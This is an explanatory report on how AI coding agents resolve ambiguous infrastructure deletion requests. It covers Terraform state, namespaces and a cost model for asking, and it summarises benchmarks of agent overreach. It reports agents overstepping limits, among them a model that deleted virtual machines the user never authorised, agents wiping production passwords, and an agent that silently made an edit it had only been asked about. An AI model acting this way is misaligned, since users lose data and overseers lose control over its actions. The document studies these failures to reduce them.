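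The same test works on requests to an agent. "Get rid of the old database, it costs us $15 a month" must refer to the live resource, since a block in a file costs nothing. "Get rid of the old database, it keeps breaking the plan" more likely refers to the block or the binding. Many requests don't include a reason like these.

Engineers often use names loosely, which rarely causes trouble while the configuration, the state file and the live resources match. If someone asks how big the database is, the answer is the same in `main.tf`, the state file and AWS. But a deletion can affect one of them and leave the others in place, so it matters which one the person means. "Terraform" can mean the program, the configuration, the state file or, in a phrase such as "everything in Terraform", the live resources. "The staging site" can mean a hostname, the pods behind it or a complete test environment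 with its own database.

### Four requests and their readings

Suppose the shop has copied its orders to a new database and left the old one running. It also keeps a test copy of the site in a Kubernetes namespace called `staging`. A namespace is a named section of a cluster that groups related objects.

| Request | Possible meaning | What it would delete |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove the old database from Terraform" | Stop managing it | The block and the binding; the database keeps running |
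| | Shut it down for good | The database and its orders, as well as the block and the binding |
| | Tidy `main.tf` | The block now, and the database at the next apply unless the agent prevents it |
| "Delete the staging namespace" | Delete it from the cluster | Every object in it, and any disk with the `Delete` policy |
| | Empty it for a fresh installation | The applications, but not the namespace or its access rules |
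| | Delete its manifest from Git | The file; if a GitOps controller prunes, also the namespace and its contents |
| | Retire the whole test site | The namespace and its contents, plus the site's DNS records and any test database at AWS |
| "Clean up the unused DNS entries" | Delete records that point to nothing | Dangling records |
| | Delete names that nobody looks up | Quiet records, including some that still matter |
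| | Delete records missing from Terraform | Records that people or other teams made by hand |
| "Get rid of the duplicates" | Delete second copies of live resources | One server or database from each pair |
| | Merge two blocks for the same server | One block and its binding; the server keeps running |
| | Delete repeated orders | Rows inside the database |

In ordinary English, "remove the old database from Terraform" suggests that Terraform should stop tracking the database and leave it in place, just as removing a name from a list doesn't harm the person. But Terraform users also say this when they want the database destroyed.

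An engineer who asks an agent to "delete the staging namespace" may not know everything the namespace holds. kubectl can delete it with one command, and if the data team runs a test database there, the command deletes that too. The name also doesn't identify the cluster, because two clusters can each have a `staging` namespace and kubectl acts on whichever cluster its settings select.

In the DNS request, the engineer hasn't chosen any records, so the agent has to decide which ones count as "unused". Recent lookup counts are a poor guide, because a backup site's name may get no lookups until the main site fails. Some records only prove to another company, such as an email provider, that the shop owns the domain. These may get few lookups, but deleting one can stop a service from working.

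With duplicates, the agent also has to work out which resource in each pair to remove. At DataTalks.Club it was the newer one, but after a migration it is usually the older one. If the duplicates are two blocks for one server, the agent has to remove one of the bindings from Terraform's state instead of just deleting a block.

### Telling the readings apart

A stated purpose is usually the best evidence of what a request means, because the agent can check which readings would achieve it. If the shop wants to save money, removing the old database only from the state won't help, since AWS will keep charging for it. If the shop is handing the database to the data team, destroying it would leave nothing to hand over. A purpose can also require more than deleting the database. To stop holding former customers' addresses, the shop would have to delete the backups too.

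The verb in a request is often weaker evidence of its meaning than the verb's object. "Destroy" and "tear down" normally refer to live resources, while "stop tracking" refers to a record. "Remove" and "drop" can refer to either, and Terraform uses "remove" for both. In "remove the `orders` block", the object shows that the request is about a file, although the engineer may not have considered what the next apply will do.

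Recent work in the repository can show why the engineer made the request. If the last few commits created a new database and pointed the web application to it, the old one is probably no longer needed. But if the data team has an open proposal to import the old database into its own configuration, the engineer almost certainly wants Terraform to stop managing the database without deleting it. The agent should check the dates, because the proposal could be left over from a handover that was abandoned last year.

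Whether a resource holds data or receives traffic affects what the request probably means and how much damage a mistake would do. If the "old" database accepted connections this morning, either the migration isn't finished or the agent has the wrong database. Seeing no connections is less conclusive, because an accounting program may connect only at the end of the month.

Whether the resource can be destroyed is up to its owner. If tags and audit logs show that the data team created it, the engineer can ask the agent to remove the shop's binding to it, but only the data team can agree to destroy it.

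### Comparing the costs of destroying, keeping and asking

When the evidence leaves some doubt, the agent can compare expected costs. Let p be the chance that the user wants the resource destroyed. D is the cost of destroying it when the user wanted to keep it, K is the cost of keeping it when the user wanted it gone, and A is the cost of asking. If the user's answer settles the matter, the expected costs are:

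- Destroy: (1 − p) × D
- Keep: p × K
- Ask: A

The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule. In this example, losing a production database would cost the shop $50,000 in lost orders and repairs, and keeping it by mistake would mean paying for four months before anyone noticed. The test server is empty, and Terraform can rebuild it in a few minutes.

| | Old production database | Empty test server |
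|---|---|---|
| p | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| D | $50,000 | $10 |
| K | $60 | $20 |
| A | $5 | $5 |
| Expected cost of destroying | $2,500 | $0.50 |
| Expected cost of keeping | $57 | $19 |
| Expected cost of asking | $5 | $5 |

The agent should ask before destroying the database, even though it is 95% sure that the user wants it gone. Destroying it without asking would be better only if (1 − p) × D were less than A, which requires p to exceed 99.99%. An agent can't measure its certainty that precisely, but it doesn't need to, because ordinary evidence about an ambiguous request wouldn't justify that much confidence.

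The loss from asking about the test server is ten times the loss from going ahead. Asking is wasteful when the user has named the resource, it is empty, and the shop can easily recreate it. The name makes a misunderstanding unlikely, and the other two conditions mean that one would do little harm. The agent should still check that the server is empty, which it can do without asking anyone.

The agent can also lower the expected cost of deleting before it decides. If it saves a snapshot first, a wrong deletion might cost $1,000 instead of $50,000, which brings the expected cost down to $50. Asking is still cheaper, at $5. Suppose the agent then finds that the new database contains every order and that nothing has connected to the old one for 90 days. If this raises p to 0.99 and lowers D to $500, the expected cost of deleting is also $5.

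At night, nobody may be available to answer. If waiting for a reply would hold up other work and cost $200, keeping the database is the cheapest choice at $57. The agent can leave it running, finish whatever doesn't depend on it and ask the engineer in the morning.

A request to clean up a group of resources is riskier than it looks because the agent can be wrong about each one. If it picks 40 DNS records to delete and is 95% sure of each, it should expect about two mistakes. The chance that all 40 are right is only about 13%, assuming the mistakes are independent.

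### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Both companies have published guidance on how their models should interpret unclear requests. OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, while remaining under human oversight.

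In a passage of the new text quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't fully anticipate, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. The model can raise consequences the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. An agent asked to forget the old database could therefore point out that the shop will keep paying for it, but shouldn't destroy it just because it predicts the engineer will eventually want that.

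OpenAI also wants the agent to stay within an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compares this rule, introduced in September 2025, to a consultant's contract that sets out the permitted work. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the current version in which the model books a business trip with limits of $4,000 and 24 hours. It may not exceed either, even if doing so would benefit the user. In the shop's case, permission to delete three idle servers wouldn't cover a fourth that looks just as idle.

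According to thezvi, the revision also tells the model not to get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. With infrastructure as code, this would mean that an agent forbidden to delete a database also can't remove the database's block from the code so that the pipeline deletes it.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the rule on side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. Users and developers can explicitly override principles at this level. The rule was previously at the root level, which they can't override. thezvi regrets the change but adds that Opus, an Anthropic model, judged that it makes no functional difference. That seems roughly right, since the older rule already applied only within whatever scope the user had agreed to.

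Under one part that remains at the root level, the model should treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or evaluation. By the same reasoning, an agent that sees "test" in a database's name shouldn't assume that deleting it is harmless.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, now superseded, gave the example of an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes every file. It told agents that are unsure what the user wants to minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding, which is close to the (1 − p) × D in the calculation above. It also recommended backups and dry runs before irreversible steps, and a record of what the agent did and how to reverse it.

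In another example in that version, a user asks the assistant to clean up their email by unsubscribing from newsletters they don't read and deleting promotional messages from the last six months. The approved response offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the messages instead of deleting them. This sets a high standard for deleting without confirmation, since the user had been fairly precise about what to delete. By the same standard, an agent should certainly confirm a vague request about a database.

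In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, but someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid losing time waiting for a human, for instance by making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

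Anthropic generally prefers broad principles to fixed rules, since people and models can apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated. It reserves fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviours. A team that wants Claude to ask before every database deletion should therefore put that in its own instructions or, better, enforce it through permissions.

These documents set out the companies' aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. Researchers have had to measure separately what agents do with vague requests.

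### The objection that agents ask too much

An agent that asks about every deletion saves its user little work and may not make the work safer. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI warned that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could make users approve everything out of habit. Users can also switch off the confirmation prompts, and Grigorev was running Claude Code without them when it began duplicating his platform.

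Let r be the chance that a user approves a wrong deletion without noticing the mistake. In the decision rule, the expected cost of asking then rises from A to A + r × (1 − p) × D. If users miss one wrong deletion in ten, asking about the old production database costs $255 instead of $5, which is more than the $57 cost of keeping it. With these figures, asking is the best choice only if users miss no more than about 2% of wrong deletions.

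This is a good argument against careless questions, but the agent can avoid most of those by looking first. Before it asks about duplicates, it can compare creation dates, check which server the DNS record points to and see which database is receiving orders. These checks change nothing and may answer the question. But they can't always reveal what the shop intends, because the old database looks the same in AWS whether the shop plans to delete it or hand it over.

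If doubt remains, the agent should ask one question that lists the exact objects and the consequences of each choice. For the old database, it could write:

> By "remove", do you want me to destroy the AWS database `the-database-identifier` in Ohio, or keep it running and only stop managing it in Terraform? It holds 20 GB of data, and its last connection was on 3 June. If I destroy it, I'll save a final snapshot first. Keeping it running costs about $15 a month.

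The user can't just answer "yes" to this without thinking, and the identifier, region and date could help them notice if the agent has found the wrong database. A list like this would probably have prevented the `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club.

Long lists are harder, because a user may skim 40 DNS records as carelessly as they would approve 40 separate prompts. The agent can group the records by the evidence for deleting them. Nine records that point to terminated servers need only a glance, but one that another team created last month should be at the top, with that team's name beside it.

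## What agents do with underspecified operations requests

When a request doesn't make clear which object it refers to, agents often pick one and act on it, and it is usually the wrong one. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on routine operations requests that are harmless in themselves. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, gives the example "prepare the directory for a clean run", which an ordinary user might write and an agent might interpret too broadly.

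### How UnderSpecBench works

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 task families, such as deleting old Git branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family comes from a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. They also cite PocketOS as an example of an underspecified request, but it is a loose fit because nobody there had asked for a deletion.

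For each family, they wrote one fully explicit request by hand and made 31 variants by replacing parts of it, for 2,208 requests in all. The variants differ in three respects:

| What varies | Levels | Clearest or safest wording | Vaguest or riskiest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 4 | States the action in full | Leaves out context and hints at production |
| Target | 4 | Names one object uniquely | Uses a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects |
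| Blast radius | 2 | Places the action on a contained system | Places it on a shared or production system |

Only the wording of the request changes, while the files, tools, services and correct action stay the same. The agent works in an isolated container and runs commands without anyone's approval. Afterwards, a program compares the container's state with its state before the run, and checks the changes against lists of the objects the agent should have changed and those it should have left alone.

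One family involves Terraform's lock on the state file. If a run crashes, its lock can stay behind and block later runs until someone releases it with `terraform force-unlock`. In the shop, the task might be to release a stale lock on the test workspace while a colleague's apply holds a valid lock on production. The scoring would then work like this:

| Outcome | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
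| Safe success | The agent does what the user intended and nothing more | It releases only the test lock |
| Wrong target | It acts on an object the user didn't mean | It releases the production lock, so a second run could write the state file during the apply |
| Over-scope | It does more than the task requires | It releases every lock, including the right one |

Ji and colleagues say that an agent "oversteps" if its run is wrong-target, over-scope or both. The published rates imply that 84% to 95% of wrong-target runs also counted as over-scope, depending on the model and harness, so adding the two rates would count most wrong-target runs twice.

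### How often the agents overstepped

The study covers five model-harness pairs. OpenCode is an open-source harness, and Codex is OpenAI's harness. The first four numeric columns are percentages of all runs.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstepped | No action | Asked a question | Overstepped, among runs with an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 52.3 | 38.3 | 58 |
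| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 42.5 | 10.5 | 56 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 56 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 44.5 | 56 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 51.9 | 31.8 | 68 |

The abstract states that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs violated a boundary, but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the rate was 27.0% to 46.3%, which is how often a request led to a wrong action.

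DeepSeek V4 had the most safe successes and the most violations because it acted in 83% of runs, while the other models acted in about half. It would rank first on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks.

The next table shows how wording affected the results, with all five pairings combined. Each cell gives the figure for the clearest or safest wording, then the figure for the vaguest or riskiest.

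| | Intent | Target | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 72.3% → 58.5% | 70.9% → 59.5% | 65.5% → 64.0% |
| Safe success, among acted runs | 50.9% → 29.4% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 42.4% → 43.0% |
| Wrong target, among acted runs | 31.9% → 50.4% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 37.3% → 37.6% |
| Over-scope, among acted runs | 47.3% → 66.3% | 31.4% → 87.0% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Vagueness about the target lowered safe success the most. Some of that drop follows from the design, because several objects fit the vaguest requests but the scoring accepts only one, so an agent that guesses will usually fail. The more important result is that agents kept guessing, acting in 59.5% of runs when the target was vaguest, compared with 70.9% when the request named it exactly. The share of all runs that ended in a violation rose from about 23% with exact targets to about 54% with the vaguest ones.

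When requests named the target exactly, nearly a third of the agents' actions still overstepped. Some of those requests were vague about the intended action, so the figure doesn't show how agents handle a completely explicit request.

### Why agents hardly reacted to the blast radius

Under the decision rule for asking, an agent that is unsure of its target should ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm. The agents in this study acted almost as often when the request mentioned a shared or production system as when it didn't. The combined figures give DeepSeek V4 extra weight, but even with the five pairings weighted equally, the rate of acting fell only from 58.0% to 55.9%. Refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs.

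Ji and colleagues conclude that agents respond to missing information but not to potential damage. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the averages combine vague requests with requests that name one production server and specify exactly what to do with it. Going ahead with the specific requests can be correct. A better test would check whether mentioning production makes agents more cautious when the target is also unclear.

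Mentioning production also changes only the wording of the request. The container holds the same objects either way, so an agent that looks around finds no additional danger. Because the vaguer levels of intent also hint at production, some of the agents' caution about danger may be counted as an effect of intent. With Haiku in OpenCode, the action rate fell from 60.9% at the second level of intent to 30.7% at the third. The study shows that mentioning production in the request has little effect by itself, but it does not show that agents would ignore live traffic or customer data that they found themselves.

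### Shared controls

Agents overstepped most when the task involved a control that several services share. Over-scope rates were 59.8% for deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring tasks, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% in the other seven task groups.

The researchers attribute this to what the agent has to edit. Deleting a Git branch affects only that branch, and the worst likely mistake is to delete another one. But an agent asked to silence a disk alert from the shop's test server has to add a rule to the alerting system, and a rule that matches all disk alerts will silence production too. Checking only the test server would miss the mistake, because its alert has been silenced as requested. The same can happen with a log-retention setting that covers every service, or a command that clears a website's whole cache instead of one folder.

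This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out others. Each of the two groups has only seven or eight task families, and they include the tasks that rely most on simulated tools. The smallest sufficient change is probably harder to define for an alerting rule than for a branch, so the scoring may be stricter for alerting rules.

### Asking instead of acting

The share of runs that ended in a question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%. The model made the biggest difference. Haiku asked often in both harnesses, while DeepSeek V4 almost never did. The harness also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool, but they didn't test this.

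They recommend choosing a harness with such a tool, but their figures give this advice only modest support. A question is more useful to an engineer than a silent stop, but the extra questions in Codex didn't reduce violations. Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in 32.2% of runs in OpenCode and 32.6% in Codex, while its safe successes fell from 25.3% to 15.5% and its silent stops from 25.7% to 18.6%. It seems to have asked more in cases where it would otherwise have succeeded or stopped, and kept guessing in the rest.

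Agents asked clarifying questions more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the intent became vaguer. In Claude Code, Haiku's rate of asking rose from 30.2% at the clearest level of intent to 63.1% at the third level, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. The researchers suggest that an agent with a missing target can ask a specific question, such as which of three branches the user means, whereas an agent given a vague purpose has nothing definite to ask.

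### What UnderSpecBench leaves open

Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models from 2025, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current agents. Git and make are real, but kubectl and Helm, a tool for installing applications on Kubernetes, are simulations that reproduce the real commands' options and messages. Nobody confirms or rejects a command, and the scoring gives no credit for asking a good question.

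Each task also has only one accepted answer, so an agent that finds another reasonable solution can be marked wrong. Ji and colleagues call their rates a lower bound for agents running without confirmation, but their reasoning suggests an upper bound. They point out that real systems have human approval and more context for working out what a user means, both of which should make violations less common.

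The paper also has internal inconsistencies. Its task list has seven families for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, but its limitations section lists three. The safe-success rate for this group is near zero in that section but 12.6% in the results. One column gives the share of runs in which the agent neither did the task nor overstepped as 38.3% to 69.2%, which can't be right because adding the safe successes and violations would bring the total above 100%. None of this affects the main finding about vague targets, but the 77.2% for infrastructure tasks needs more caution.

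For infrastructure as code, the benchmark's largest gap is that it doesn't test whether agents choose to forget a resource or destroy it. The lock task is the only one related to Terraform, and it involves neither. The benchmark varies how clearly a request identifies its object, but not whether "remove" refers to a block, a binding or a live database. The closest task family, judging by its name, has the agent remove an outdated artifact from a manifest, and deleting the artifact itself would presumably be a violation. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would ask agents to "remove the old database from Terraform", vary the evidence about what the user wants, and check both the state file and the cloud.

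### Results with newer models

Newer models also do more than benign requests authorise, although the studies that include them cover office work and programming more than operations. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 on 286 tasks developed from 44 real cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorised. Each task specifies in advance which actions would exceed the user's authorisation. For instance, a user might let an agent read a programming forum for help but not post there from the user's account.

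The agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of the four models, at about 15%. These rates can't show whether newer models have improved on those in UnderSpecBench, because the tasks are different and many of the ones here aren't vague. The rate was about the same in runs where the agent completed the task, at 19.1%. It also barely changed with reasoning effort, from 19.3% at the low setting to 19.1% at the high one.

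Zhang and colleagues also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action would cause direct harm. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it would cause harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Blast radius also had a weak effect in UnderSpecBench, but these pairs are better evidence because they change the consequences of the action as well as the wording.

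In this study, the agent could also ask a simulated user questions. Agents went too far in 14.0% of the runs where they asked before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for model, harness, reasoning effort and task type. This doesn't prove that asking prevented violations, because an agent that asks may be acting more cautiously throughout that run. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked least often, in 8.3% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6%.

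*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested whether agents act when nobody has requested a change. The study cut 100 real programming sessions partway through and had a model play the user from there, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked how feasible a change was, and the agent replied that it had already made it. Some of the edits were trivial. A person who checked ten sessions disagreed with the automatic judge three times, each time over edits that affected only comments or documents. Still, an engineer who asks an agent why the old database is running might want to tell it to answer without changing anything.

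### Stating the scope and choosing the harness

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests two measures that a team can take without changing the model. Its benchmark has 500 harmless requests. In one, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds project files, some rubbish and `.env.old`, the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four products in the study deleted the passwords.

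The first measure is to tell the agent what it may touch. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on 76 hand-picked tasks, with and without a paragraph stating the permitted scope. Removing the paragraph raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the larger benchmark, where other features of the tasks also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Stating the scope therefore seems to help, but probably by less than the smaller test suggests.

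The second measure is to choose a more cautious harness. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that asks before continuing. Codex and Gemini CLI were in between, at 5.4% and 10.4%. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so its caution did not obviously reduce task completion, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. The rates for the other three may be somewhat too high, because about a quarter of the violations in a sample were false alarms.

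Zhang and colleagues found almost no such difference. Averaged over their four models, the rates for OpenHands and two other harnesses were all between 18.1% and 19.7%. They gave every harness the same way to contact the user, which may have removed much of OpenHands's advantage. If so, a team would learn more from how a harness handles questions and approvals than from its name.

### OpenAI's evidence from its own use

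OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on real coding work from inside the company. OpenAI had both models continue the beginnings of past sessions with simulated tools, and used a monitoring model to grade the results. Sol more often than GPT-5.5 took actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, a category that includes deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. It attributes the problem partly to Sol's persistence and partly to its assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

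In a separate test of whether models avoid overwriting a user's changes, OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 0.88, Sol at 0.83 and Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, at 0.73. OpenAI gave earlier models extra instructions to be careful but dropped those instructions for GPT-5.6, so the decline may not be entirely due to the models.

Some deletions are unrelated to how the agent interpreted the request. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it had full access to the computer. It had tried to change the variable that holds the home directory's location and accidentally wiped the directory, which a clarifying question about the task wouldn't have prevented.

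The system card also describes a case that closely resembles a wrong-target error in UnderSpecBench. A user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which the card calls 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them in the namespace it searched, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed their running processes and force-deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

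The user's request was as specific as the clearest wording in UnderSpecBench. Better wording wouldn't have helped, because the doubt arose only when a search found nothing. An empty result can mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. The agent needed to search elsewhere or ask, since the user's permission covered only the three machines they had named.

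## Whether agents should work through files or through cloud interfaces

GPT-5.6 Sol picked the wrong virtual machines and began deleting them immediately, so its user could object only afterwards. If Sol had needed to propose the deletion in a file, someone could have rejected it before Sol deleted anything. But working through files takes longer, and some repairs can't wait for a review. An agent can also call the cloud directly and update the files afterwards.

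### The arguments for each route

The main argument for files is that people can check an agent's work before it takes effect. Firefly points out that a team can read Terraform files to see what an agent intends to create, whereas direct calls end up in the provider's logs. Terraform's plan also shows effects that the files can't, such as whether an edit will replace a database. Git keeps a history of the edits, and because Terraform makes changes from the files, the files and the live resources match afterwards without extra work.

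Agents have also weakened the complaint that files are slow to write. HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform is the control plane for AI-driven infrastructure* argues that writing code now takes seconds instead of days, so verification and approval now cause the delay. mkdev's *Terraform in the AI Agents Age* adds that Terraform's lock keeps parallel agent sessions from interfering with each other, though only for runs that share a state file.

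None of this helps if nobody reads the plan. Grigorev's agent worked through Terraform and still deleted his platform.

The case for direct calls is strongest during an incident. A command can target a single live resource, and the provider accepts or rejects it within seconds. An apply may also carry out edits that colleagues merged but hadn't yet applied, which is unwelcome during an outage. Direct calls also reach resources that no file describes, such as a server someone built by hand. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) similarly argues that, in business software, a fixed set of tools limits an agent to the functions built into it, while an agent with a terminal can write its own code against the API.

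The quick feedback can be unclear, however. Li and colleagues describe provider errors as late feedback, because after a failed call the agent has to guess whether its information was out of date, the account had reached a limit, or another operation was in progress. Direct repairs also don't always last. In an expanded version of *InfraBench*, agents across 18 harness-model pairings passed 91.5% of the immediate repair checks and 80.9% of the durability checks.

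People who favour a mixture point out that operators already use both routes. The engineers in Yang and colleagues' reconciliation paper had good reasons to bypass Terraform, so a ban on direct changes would probably fail in an emergency. The team can instead allow direct changes and plan to update the file afterwards to match. NSync does this from audit logs, which don't contain the reason for a change. An agent that has just made a repair still has the reason in its conversation, so it is well placed to write the file edit itself.

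The weakness of this approach is that the file stays wrong until the edit takes effect, and anyone who runs an apply before then can undo the repair. Li and colleagues object to later reconciliation on similar grounds. They are developing CloudWeaver, a layer beneath every interface that intercepts each call, whether it comes from Terraform or a command line. CloudWeaver works out which resources the call would affect and compares it with other sessions' ongoing operations. For example, an agent can't delete a subnet while another agent is creating a server in it. This should prevent collisions between changes made through files and those made through cloud interfaces, but someone would still have to correct `main.tf`.

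### Four interfaces compared

Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues compared the interfaces directly in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*. They built four simple agents and had them manage virtual machines on Azure, with three creation tasks, three updates and five monitoring tasks. The web agent used GPT-4o, and the others used Azure Copilot, which was based on GPT-4. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of steps:

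| Interface | Creating | Updating | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python library (SDK) | 67%, 4.5 steps | 67%, 2.0 steps | 80%, 1.25 steps |
| Command line | 100%, 1.6 steps | 67%, 3.0 steps | 80%, 1.0 step |
| Terraform | 100%, 2.0 steps | 33%, 5.0 steps | 40%, 2.5 steps |
| Web console | 33%, 46.0 steps | 67%, 20.0 steps | 100%, 2.75 steps |

Terraform was as reliable as the command line for creating machines, and nearly as quick. It did badly at monitoring because Terraform files describe what should exist, not how busy it is. The web agent did best at monitoring because Azure's console shows that information, including some that the other interfaces don't offer.

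The 33% for updates is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute it partly to the state file being too long for the model to read in full, and newer models can read much more text at once. They also report that the Terraform agent did best on the hardest update, changing a standard machine to a spot machine. The other agents had to replace the machine step by step and failed to save the old machine's image.

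Every rate in the table is a multiple of a third or a fifth, which matches the number of tasks. The gap between 33% and 67% may therefore reflect a single task, which is too little to rank the interfaces for updates. Project Vera's *The quest for AI Agents as DevOps* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, reports that the command-line and SDK agents struggled with updates while the web agent did surprisingly well. However, the table shows the same 67% rate for all three, and the web agent needed 20 steps.

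The study measured whether agents finished their tasks, but not whether a reviewer could have caught a mistake or whether the files still matched the cloud afterwards. It therefore can't settle whether agents should work through files. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues recommend combining interfaces, with the command line for speed, Terraform for large updates and the web console for monitoring. They warn that combining interfaces can cause drift, and suggest locks to coordinate the changes made through them.

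### Letting ordinary code edit the file

Agents that work through files can damage a file while editing it. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, proposes that the model name the change and ordinary code make the edit. The method is for GitOps, where a damaged manifest can quickly damage the cluster.

Suppose an agent is scaling the shop's web application from three copies to five. It outputs a short structured request with the object's kind (`Deployment`), its name (`web`), the field (`spec.replicas`), the new value (5) and a reason. A program then finds the manifest and replaces only the characters of the old value, so comments and formatting stay as they were. If the program finds no match, or can't choose between several, it rejects the request. Otherwise it opens a pull request, which a person has to merge.

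Davineni compared this method with three in which the model writes the text. In one, it rewrites the whole file. In the other two, it writes a diff, which is a list of lines to remove and add, either once or with up to two retries after an error. Each method had 83 changes to make, five times each:

| Method | Correct with Gemini 3.7 Flash | Correct with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code edits the named field | 100% | 100% |
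| Model rewrites the file | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Model writes a diff | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Model writes a diff, with retries | 9.2% | 10.8% |

The 100% measures only the code. Davineni gave the program the correct field and value, so no model took part and the two columns had to be the same. If an agent names the wrong container, the program will edit that container exactly as instructed.

Sonnet's rewrites were nearly as good, with 10 failures in 415 runs. The failures involved six changes that Sonnet made correctly in other runs, so a team couldn't have predicted them. Rewriting also uses about 9,300 tokens (the units in which models produce text) per edit, compared with 50 to 150 for the structured request.

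The diffs failed mostly because they gave wrong line numbers, which a strict tool rejects. Davineni therefore tried 415 Sonnet diffs with more tolerant tools. GNU patch, a standard program for applying diffs, accepted 96.4% of them, but 14.0% of the 415 produced a wrong result without any error message. Several services in a manifest may have the same line, such as `cpu: 100m`, and the tool can change the line in the wrong service, as if the agent had chosen the wrong target. A tool that ignored the line numbers but required a unique match applied 67.5% of the diffs, all correctly.

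Davineni concludes that no method in which the model writes the text is suitable for unattended use, but mentions search-and-replace edits without testing them. Many coding agents use these edits, in which the model supplies the old text and the new text. The careful tool's results suggest that they could be safe if the harness refuses whenever the old text appears more than once.

Davineni tested only Kubernetes manifests, though the same idea would suit changing one number in `main.tf`. About 80 of the 83 changes were in a single file, and two models are too few to show how the results vary with model ability. The method can change an existing value but can't add a container, and it doesn't handle manifests that another tool generates from templates. In separate tests of whether it rejects bad requests, it failed to reject one kind, involving a YAML shorthand that reuses a value from elsewhere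 in the file, and edited the wrong line.

### Products that act first and record afterwards

Spacelift, a company that runs Terraform and similar tools for its customers, offers Intent, a product that lets an agent create resources without writing configuration. SiliconANGLE's *Spacelift enables instant, ‘codeless’ infrastructure provisioning for cloud workloads* (2025) reported Intent's launch that October. When a user asks for a storage bucket, for example, the agent passes the request to Intent through MCP. Intent checks the request against the team's policies, calls the cloud through OpenTofu's provider plug-ins, and then updates its own state and history.

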